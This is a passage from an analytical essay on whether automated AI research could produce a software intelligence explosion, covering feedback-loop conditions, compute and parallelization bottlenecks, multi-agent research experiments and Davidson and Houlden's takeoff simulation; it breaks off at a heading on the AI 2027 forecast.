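Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that doesn't require constant exponents. It uses the elasticity of each link in the loop, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability adds 0.3% to research effort, then the original gain adds 0.6% to research effort.

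The last link leads from research effort back to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call its strength the return to research, and estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort during a period of steady progress. This already takes into account that improvements get harder to find. Progress speeds up by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

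With a return to research of 1.5, the example gives 1.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, so progress would gradually slow down. If each 1% gain in capability added 0.4% to research effort instead of 0.3%, the product would be 1.2 and progress would speed up. Davidson and Houlden's r > 1 is the same condition applied to a loop in which labour rises in proportion to software.

The general form is useful because it separates quantities that companies could measure. Applying it requires an estimate of how much more research gets done when a slightly more capable model arrives, not a complete theory of how intelligence contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition to current models in a very rough calculation and got a product below 1. The links can get stronger or weaker over time, so the condition may hold for a while and then fail.

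### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The capability in this condition is the ability to improve AI algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad capabilities that make AI valuable in the rest of the economy. An AI company could have a strong self-improvement loop in tasks that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making code run faster, while its models improved only gradually at work where good data are scarce and success is hard to judge. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, perhaps without speeding up economic growth.

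The line between narrow and broad is blurry. Work in mathematics and much of programming is also easy to check, so acceleration confined to such tasks could still matter a great deal. A narrow system might also discover something generally useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that the research AI can automate is too narrow to drive a rapid takeoff. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test, but people don't always find the model with the lowest error more useful. The best researchers have to balance many goals and combine ideas that interfere with each other. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

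Even within AI research, progress can stall when AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only the second. If they make it ten times as efficient, training needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original compute, an overall gain of 1.8-fold. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98-fold, and no further improvement to the second process can bring it to twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt.

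A spurt can also end because an algorithm gets close to its limit. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks whose results are easy to check, and some of those tasks may have little room left for improvement. A company that measured the loop during a spurt could find that the loop met the condition for acceleration and wrongly conclude that it would continue to meet it. To restart progress, AI would have to begin improving whichever part had become the constraint.

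### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect machines to keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that they may approach human intelligence, but thinks the more extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. His other reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, that one bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that resources and physical laws impose limits, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

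There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He expects the same of AI research because the difficulty lies in the problems, whether humans or machines work on them.

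The law of motion already includes this difficulty as β. In the semiconductor example, an 18-fold fall in productivity means that keeping up the same pace took about 18 times the research effort, or about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That implies an r of about 5, in line with the estimates of 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson report for computing hardware. If chips had been able to do all the research on better chips, returns this high would have been more than enough for growth to accelerate, despite the fall in productivity.

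Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure performance. Each additional 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The models in this section also depend on growth in research output, which could come from more copies working faster, even without exponential growth in intelligence. This answer works less well for the part of r that comes from capability, where the exchange rate is uncertain.

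Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth would be sustained is harder to answer. He criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with a single comparison, between the computer pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Turing's greater design ability led to a huge difference in what they designed, but he was working at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Estimates of r have a milder version of the same problem. The computer-vision data cover about a decade, and Davidson and Houlden have to guess how r changes over the next ten orders of magnitude.

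Thorstad uses human population to show how such extrapolations fail, while *Once AI Research is Automated* uses it to illustrate acceleration. In 1960, a well-known model that fitted past population growth predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The two uses of the example are compatible, because population growth accelerated for many centuries but stopped accelerating long before 2026.

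The remaining dispute is about how much acceleration would be enough to matter. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote in response to sceptics including Thorstad, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The table above gives some reason to agree. With a large initial speed-up, a company could get a thousandfold improvement in software within months even if r were below 1, and Thorstad's case against sustained growth doesn't rule that out.

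### Friction in the loop

Lambert expects improvement to be "lossy", meaning that friction uses up more and more of the gain as companies add compute and agents. Coordination is one source of friction. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that direct other agents to face the same problem before long, especially because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

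Davidson's co-author on *Rebooting the Singularity* gave a partial answer in an online discussion of the paper. The argument was that a company hiring more engineers has to accept weaker candidates as it runs out of strong ones, whereas every copy of its best engineer would be as good as the original. A critic replied that the copies would all share that engineer's blind spots. The earlier evidence on teams of copies supports the critic, at least for current models.

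Human control over resources is another source of friction. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to let AI systems run experiments with billions of dollars' worth of compute by themselves, so managers will keep deciding which projects get chips. Davidson and Houlden assume a scenario without this friction, in which nobody pauses to understand new developments, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a company would ever hand its research over to AI so completely, which an estimate of r can't settle.

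Friction, too, can stop an acceleration only if it increases as software improves. Suppose duplicated work and internal politics waste half of a company's AI labour at every stage. With p = 0.3, progress is about 19% slower throughout, but r is unchanged, so if r is above 1, each doubling still takes less time than the last. Lambert expects the losses to increase with the number of agents. Davidson and Houlden's parallel penalty already includes some of that increase, so Lambert's objection holds only if the true penalty is more severe than they assume or gets worse as the workforce grows.

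Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. If that means the software level, S, would rise by the same amount each year, the law of motion requires β = 1.3 and an r of about 0.23, well below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. But if it means scores on a capability index, exponential growth in effective compute has so far produced linear progress. AI labour could then keep growing exponentially, or even accelerate a little, and Lambert's prediction would still look right.

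## Limits from experiment compute and from working in parallel

In the previous section's models, AI labour can grow a thousandfold or more while the compute for testing ideas stays the same. The law of motion assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though each further one takes more thinking to replace. Sceptics doubt this, and also that a company could usefully divide its research among millions of AI copies, even with plenty of chips.

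### How far labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using 10% more compute per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses 25% more, σ is 2.5 and the two inputs replace each other easily. If it hardly changes the mix because each input is of little use without the other, σ is close to 0.

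The standard formula that keeps this elasticity constant is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

pace of progress = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L is research labour and E is experiment compute, both measured relative to their levels before full automation, so the pace starts at 1. As before, α is the weight of labour. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the product used so far, L^α × E^(1−α), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. Under this form, enough labour can produce any pace of progress.

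Any value of ρ below 0 does set a cap. Take equal weights and ρ = −0.2, with experiment compute fixed at 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and the pace approaches

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32.

No workforce, however large, fast or clever, could make progress more than 32 times as fast.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 1,000,000× labour | Cap |
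|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32× | 1,000× | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses this formula to set out the objection before arguing against it. Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between 2 and 100. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference is small for a tenfold increase in labour, which makes progress 2.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0. But with a thousandfold increase, progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2, and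 Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation starts with a 900-fold increase.

Limited experiment compute can stop research from accelerating even when automation has made it much faster. Under the CES function, extra labour adds less as labour becomes more abundant. At ρ = −0.2, an extra 1% of labour raises the pace of research by 0.5% before automation, but by only 0.2% after labour has grown 900-fold. The returns to software research, r, fall in proportion. With the values from the previous section, r would fall below 1 once labour had grown just fivefold, and would drop from 1.2 to about 0.5 on the first day of full automation. Research would still be much faster than before automation, but it would slow down from there.

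### The case that the loop fizzles out

Epoch AI's early estimates of r, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, assumed that labour alone drives software progress, though the essay noted that experiments probably matter a great deal too. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this assumption is most likely wrong and that the case for an explosion depends mostly on it. If experiments and thinking complement each other, acceleration lasts only until a company runs short of compute, after which more chips must be physically made.

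Erdil and Barnett have no direct estimate of σ for AI research, so they use 0.7, which a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They say a value this low would end a software-only explosion after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. They don't show the calculation, but the falling weight of labour leads to a similar result. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and at ρ = −0.4, r drops below 1 once labour has grown 2.3-fold.

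Erdil and Barnett add two pieces of circumstantial evidence. Of the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, with both growing three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, although it can't show whether labour could replace them. They also point out that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic speed-up. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because those tools date from early 2025 or before and left most of a researcher's job untouched. Erdil and Barnett concede that all the evidence is poor and that σ could be 1 or more, but they don't think anyone should expect it.

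### Davidson's replies

Manufacturing is a doubtful guide to AI research. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Most cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods are closer to ρ = 0, perhaps because firms eventually find new methods that suit their most abundant input, as the economist Charles Jones has suggested. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

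A low ρ also implies limits on faster progress that are hard to believe. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times, which already exceeds the 5.7 times that ρ = −0.4 allows for an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, since abundant labour could shrink experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise all the code they run on, gains that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

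The cap depends on the weights as well as on ρ, and nobody has good evidence for those either. The six safety researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll expected to work at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of their compute, and at 1.18 times their usual pace with ten times as much. The CES function reproduces both answers if ρ is about −0.6 and compute has a weight of only 0.12, which puts the cap at about 38. If we replace the 60% with the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred, ρ is about −1 and the cap is 6. Changing this one guess about how much frontier researchers depend on compute therefore lowers the cap from a level that would hardly matter for months to one that would matter immediately.

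Davidson's most important reply is that the scarce input is experiments, which is a different thing from compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, using the same chips. Better software would then increase both inputs together. If labour and experiments both double, so does research input, whatever the value of ρ, and the cap goes away. (To use this in the law of motion, one would also have to re-estimate β, because past researchers enjoyed the same benefit and the historical record already includes it.)

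A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Efficiency gains don't increase the number of these experiments, because companies use the same gains to make their largest models more capable. Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade while algorithmic progress has not slowed.

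Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for fixed compute, because they hold that near-frontier experiments matter most and that companies haven't been able to run more of them. If near-frontier experiments do matter most, the small cut is reasonable, but the compute bottleneck is serious. The bottleneck is mild if small experiments do just as well, but then growing compute deserves more credit for past progress and r should be lower. Davidson's case for acceleration uses the first assumption to estimate r and the second to argue that the bottleneck is mild, and it is hard to hold both at full strength.

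Davidson accepts that compute may limit progress, but he still gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware. He also suggests that sceptics could accept and defend a low maximum speed, which seems to be their most promising argument.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They gathered figures on staff, wages, compute and the rental price of chips for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys its research inputs as cheaply as it can, the compute it uses per employee should respond to the price of compute relative to wages, and σ is the strength of that response.

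The simplest version of the estimate gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies behave this way when compute is a good replacement for labour.

They then changed the unit from a quantity of compute to a near-frontier experiment. Training runs had grown so fast that each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies were spending a larger share of their budgets on them, as a company does when it can't do without something. In this version, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

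In Whitfill and Wu's model, which holds compute fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β, which is an easier condition than r > 1 in the law of motion. If σ is below 1, it requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. If they did, a human team of constant size could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

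Neither estimate deserves much trust. The split between research and training compute comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, and its ratio of one to three is assumed to hold for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is the quantity the second version is about. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is less impressive than it looks. The first version uses the price of raw compute, but better algorithms had also made experiments cheaper. If the real price of an experiment of fixed ability fell further than the data show, the same change in companies' behaviour implies a lower σ.

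The first version uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu note that if it were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, whereas doing so changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Companies could get better evidence from randomised experiments of the kind Ho and Whitfill propose. These would be expensive with human teams, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the inputs are complements. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make this trade-off every week.

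### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Whether small experiments can substitute for large ones depends on which improvements a company is looking for. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, treats this as a key point of disagreement about software explosions. If the most important advances appear only in large training runs, cleverer researchers can't get around the shortage of compute by running small experiments.

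The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that it was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a low level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes a much larger training run to reach. Other changes saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, including the switch between two common optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training) and a set of refinements to the Transformer itself.

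The evidence supports both sides. Researchers can test an optimiser on a small model and expect the result to hold for a large one. Even the Transformer's advantage was visible in small runs, so a company that could run only small experiments would still have picked the right design. But it would have badly underestimated the gain, and might have rejected an idea that looked useless at that size and became valuable only at a larger one.

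A fixed supply of chips would also end the gains from using existing designs in ever larger training runs. The estimates mentioned earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach and colleagues, put annual progress in the main stage of training at 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If progress falls to the slower rate when scale stops growing, software would improve at 44% of the frontier rate (log 1.5 ÷ log 2.5). Davidson and Houlden used 56% to allow for this effect. Using 44% instead lowers their final estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.9, if the last adjustment shrinks in proportion.

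That substitution is rough. A company that stopped at today's scale would be working with enormous training runs, where progress might be faster than it has been for small models. It could also gain for a while from ideas already discovered but not yet applied at that scale. But the correction is as large as the margin by which r exceeds 1, and it lowers r.

### Work that cannot be divided

More chips wouldn't remove every limit. If a line of research takes ten three-day experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before, it will take at least thirty days with one researcher or a million. Trammell calls this serial depth and includes training runs in it, because each step needs the result of the previous one. More compute lets a company pursue more lines of research at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens any one line.

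When each step of research has to wait for an experiment, faster thinking helps less than the research function implies. If a step takes a day of thought and a day of running the experiment, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast finishes it in 1.03 days instead of 2. That makes progress 1.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thought would only double it. Under Davidson and Houlden's function, the same 30-fold gain makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Both figures could be right for different projects, since a company can sometimes shorten an experiment by making it smaller, or use the saved time to plan a better one.

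The other obstacle is coordination. Trammell points out that a second copy of an idea, unlike a second copy of most products, adds almost nothing. Doubling a factory's machines can double the number of cars it makes, but a second research team adds little if it writes the same paper as the first. Extra researchers help only if somebody can find different work for them, keep them informed of one another's results and combine their work. They can't avoid the need for coordination by testing every possible model at once, because there are far too many. Even if each of ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion combinations.

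Trammell therefore adds a variable that the standard models lack. "Parallelization technology" is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and recombine them. Examples include the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of agents and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once. At any moment, this technology limits how much research effort a company can use, and effort beyond that limit is wasted.

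The parallel penalty λ doesn't capture this. With λ = 0.6, going from 10,000 researchers to a million multiplies effective labour by 16, and so does going from a million to 100 million. Each added researcher contributes less than the last, but with enough of them progress can be arbitrarily fast. Under Trammell's ceiling, if a company can coordinate only 10,000 researchers, the next 990,000 add nothing until it finds a better way to organise them. Finding a better way is itself a research problem, and only a limited number of researchers can work on it at once.

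What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The ceiling never matters, and the standard models hold |
| Slower than research effort but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but later and more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than today's but doesn't keep accelerating |

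We can't tell from past data which of these to expect. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them, so the ceiling would have had little effect on the historical growth rates that people use to estimate r. In his model, an explosion would still require an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough.

AI researchers should start with a higher ceiling than people have, because copies are easier to add to a team, and Trammell expects a large one-off jump when they take over. He also thinks they would have an advantage because they wouldn't leave to found competing companies. Some economic models suggest that technology would advance much faster without such departures. The ceiling is still finite, and a population that grows a thousandfold a year would quickly reach even a very high one. Because the ceiling applies to the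 number of researchers, it is less of an obstacle to a company that uses its gains to make each copy more able.

### Experiments with more agents

Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger populations of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and researchers measure how far each population gets in a fixed time. Without the fixed time, the problem would get harder as the agents made progress, which would look like a failure to work in parallel. The test should also show how many more agents can usefully be added when coordination tools improve.

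Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, came close to this. They gave up to 100 agents, all running on the same fairly small model, twelve hours on each of 12 problems, ranging from speeding up code for chips to writing formal proofs. A program could score every attempt. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, adding more agents soon helped little. The first 50 achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain from 100.

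Simple statistics explains why. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N independent attempts is, on average, roughly

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln N).

Going from 100 attempts to a million raises the square root from 3.0 to 5.3, so using ten thousand times as many agents improves the best score by a little over two standard deviations. Running independent copies is therefore a very poor use of a large workforce, at least on a single problem.

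A single team of agents sharing a forum did better as it grew, up to a point, and then did worse. On all four problems where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten did best, beating the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Across all 12 problems, they scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working alone. On the formal-proof task, the best solo agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team about 55. Groups tend to settle on one approach, but separate teams can settle on different ones.

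This looks a lot like Trammell's ceiling. It also looks like a small advance in parallelization technology, since the agents were the same and only their organisation changed. How to organise agents well is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when a manager assigned the work. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), which tested agents on similar chip-code problems, found that agents with shared experience and specialised roles produced code that ran 1.9% to 27.5% faster than code from agents exploring independently. In all seven comparisons, their code was also better than code from agents that only shared experience.

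Results on AI research tasks also depend on how the agents are organised. *AIRA2*, a study from Meta (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), ran one to eight agents for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions. A single agent would have placed at about the 64th percentile of human entrants, four agents at the 77th and eight at the 76th. Eight agents that shared nothing levelled off at about the same performance as one agent. The researchers fitted a curve in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents, and it matches the data well. If we extend it far beyond the data, it puts a thousand agents at the 89th percentile. But percentiles get harder to gain near the top, and the researchers chose a curve with diminishing returns built in, so the good fit doesn't rule out a hard ceiling.

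The evidence on training small language models, the task closest to Trammell's proposal, is mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents in parallel beat one on three of four problems, but did no better on the fourth, which was training a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports better results with agents that organised themselves into three teams, for architecture, training schedule and optimiser. They found seven improvements, including one that a single agent had never proposed in 100 attempts. The paper attributes this to the wider range of ideas that several teams pursue, which is plausible, but a few improvements from one kind of run are weak evidence for it.

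Giving agents more time has run into similar limits. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their progress on research tasks in the first nine hours, then spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. On one of Wang and colleagues' problems, doubling an agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for the original six hours used the same total agent time and raised the score by 5.4 points. These plateaus probably have more to do with current agents losing track of long projects than with research in general, and agents with better memory could keep improving for longer.

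Robotics is an exception to the pattern of early saturation. *ENPIRE* (2026) had agents develop control programs for real robots, copying and merging one another's successes, and found that adding agents greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable program. But each additional agent came with its own robot, just as each additional agent in *AIRA2* came with its own chip. These experiments measure what more agents can do when their equipment grows with their number, so a company that added agents to a fixed stock of chips should expect smaller gains.

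## The growth rates the models produce

How fast AI labour would grow after full automation depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to software research, the penalty for working in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden combined estimates of all four in a simulation that Forethought published in 2025. Other forecasters have used different methods, and their results range from a few-fold a year to more than a billionfold.

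### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation holds the stock of chips fixed and applies the earlier rule for doubling times to each successive doubling of software. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero when software hits its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
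|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Parallel penalty × weight of labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

With every input at its median, the doubling time shrinks from 11.4 days to 8.6 days over about five months. By then r has fallen to 1, and the doubling time starts to lengthen. About 35 doublings occur in the first year, compared with four a year before automation.

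Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, from chips and software together. They assume that software accounts for half of that progress, so three years of progress with chips held fixed takes six years' worth of software improvement. By this measure, 35 doublings equal 4.4 years of progress. For comparison, progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, took three years, and progress from there to o3 took another three.

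The table gives the chance that at least three or ten years of progress happen within one year or four months.

| Version of the model | 3+ years in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in one year | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden round the main one-year results to 60% and 20%, and warn that even one significant figure is very rough.

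The one-year results depend little on the feedback loop. To fit three years of progress into one year, software has to improve six times as fast as before. Under the assumed range for the initial speed-up, there is a 60% chance that it improves at least that fast on the first day. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast, which has a 17% chance. If progress held its initial pace, the results would therefore be almost the same as the simulation's 57% and 18%. The loop matters more over short periods. At a steady pace, there would be only a 21% chance of three years' progress in four months, and no chance of ten years' progress.

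The headline forecast therefore mostly reflects the range of 2 to 32 assumed for the initial speed-up, which came from a few small surveys and a good deal of judgement. Someone who thinks an initial speed-up of 3 is more likely than 8 should expect much less than three years of progress in the first year, unless r is high.

### Retraining time and gradual automation

The main model does not account for the software gains a company would have to use to shorten its training runs as progress sped up. In the retraining version, this uses up one doubling of software each time the pace doubles, so if the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it doubles after six.

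This barely changes the results, partly because training runs can get longer again when progress slows, so the pace falls more gently. But this version has no minimum length for a training run. A company that couldn't train a useful model in less than a month, say, would fall behind the simulation once software was doubling every nine days.

In the gradual version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year is 32%, nearly double the main result. This version uses more generous inputs, with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years' progress hardly changes, so these inputs mainly affect the most extreme outcomes.

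### How far software could improve

Nobody has measured the distance to the software ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two steps, first the gap between AI and human learning, then the gap between human learning and the best possible learning.

A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, and that running it takes about as much compute as a human expert's brain. Its training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

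Human learning could also be much more efficient. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible sources of improvement.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
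| Combining traits that make some people abler than others | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct sharing of knowledge between copies | 3 to 10 |

The first factor comes from a rule of thumb that a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which are roughly its parameters, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. It is unknown whether the same rule applies to brains, but if it does, a smaller network with much more data could learn as much with about 30,000 times less compute.

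The low estimates multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high estimates to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude from the first step puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. That is 6 to 16 years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

This is the weakest of the four inputs. When researchers estimated the initial speed-up, multiplying a long list of separate gains produced implausible totals, and the same could happen here. Even Davidson and Houlden's nearest ceiling is a millionfold improvement away, far beyond any gain on record. They cite a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of training a GPT-2-level model over three years, and know of no much larger example over any period. But some factors could be larger than they assume, since evolution had little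 chance to explore the kinds of algorithm that computers can run.

The ceiling also explains one of their firmer conclusions, that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change in how AI works. No run of the simulation can contain 30 years of progress, because the furthest ceiling is 16 years of progress away. In four runs out of ten the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so those runs can't produce a ten-year jump whatever the other inputs are.

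### Converting years into growth multiples

Davidson and Houlden convert years of AI progress into effective compute at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. At that rate, fitting three years of progress into one year means effective compute grows a thousandfold that year, and fitting in six years means it grows a millionfold.

Their simulation measures software in a different unit, effective labour. Before any speed-up, effective labour grows 16-fold a year, while training efficiency grows only fourfold. If software is half of progress, chips contribute another fourfold, so effective compute grows 16-fold a year in total, somewhat more than the tenfold they use for the conversion.

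| Years of overall progress | Effective compute, at 10× a year | Effective compute, at 16× a year | Effective labour on fixed chips, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 16× | 256× |
| 3 | 1,000× | 4,100× | 17 million× |
| 6 | 1 million× | 17 million× | 280 trillion× |
| 10 | 10 billion× | 1.1 trillion× | 10²⁴× |

A thousandfold gain in effective labour is therefore much smaller than a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The earlier table of doubling times, in which software improved a thousandfold in 98 days at r = 1.2, measured labour. That gain equals about 15 months of ordinary progress, or an 18-fold increase in effective compute if compute grows tenfold a year.

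The last column becomes hard to interpret long before the bottom row. For six years of progress, Greenblatt's trade-off gives only about 2,800 times the raw labour, with the rest of the gain coming as greater ability. For the total to reach 280 trillion, each copy would have to be worth 100 billion of the original ones. The simulation produces such numbers because it assumes that a gain in ability is always worth the same number of extra copies, however able the copies already are. Effective compute is a safer unit for comparing forecasts, though it doesn't measure how much useful research the copies would do.

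### Greenblatt's millionfold year

Greenblatt's median estimate in the Redwood Research essay is that effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, doubling every 18 days, if the company tries to go as fast as possible. This is equivalent to about five years of overall progress at 15-fold a year (15⁵ is about 760,000).

Five years is close to the 4.4 years that Davidson and Houlden's median inputs produce. Those 4.4 years amount to about 25,000-fold growth at their tenfold rate and 150,000-fold growth at Greenblatt's 15-fold rate. The choice of conversion rate accounts for about half of the apparent gap between the two forecasts, measured in orders of magnitude.

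Greenblatt also starts with more capable copies, close to the best human researchers, while Davidson and Houlden's match a company's average researcher. That could justify a larger initial speed-up. But Greenblatt doesn't explain how he arrived at six orders of magnitude, so his estimate is better evidence of an informed person's opinion than of what a second model would predict.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

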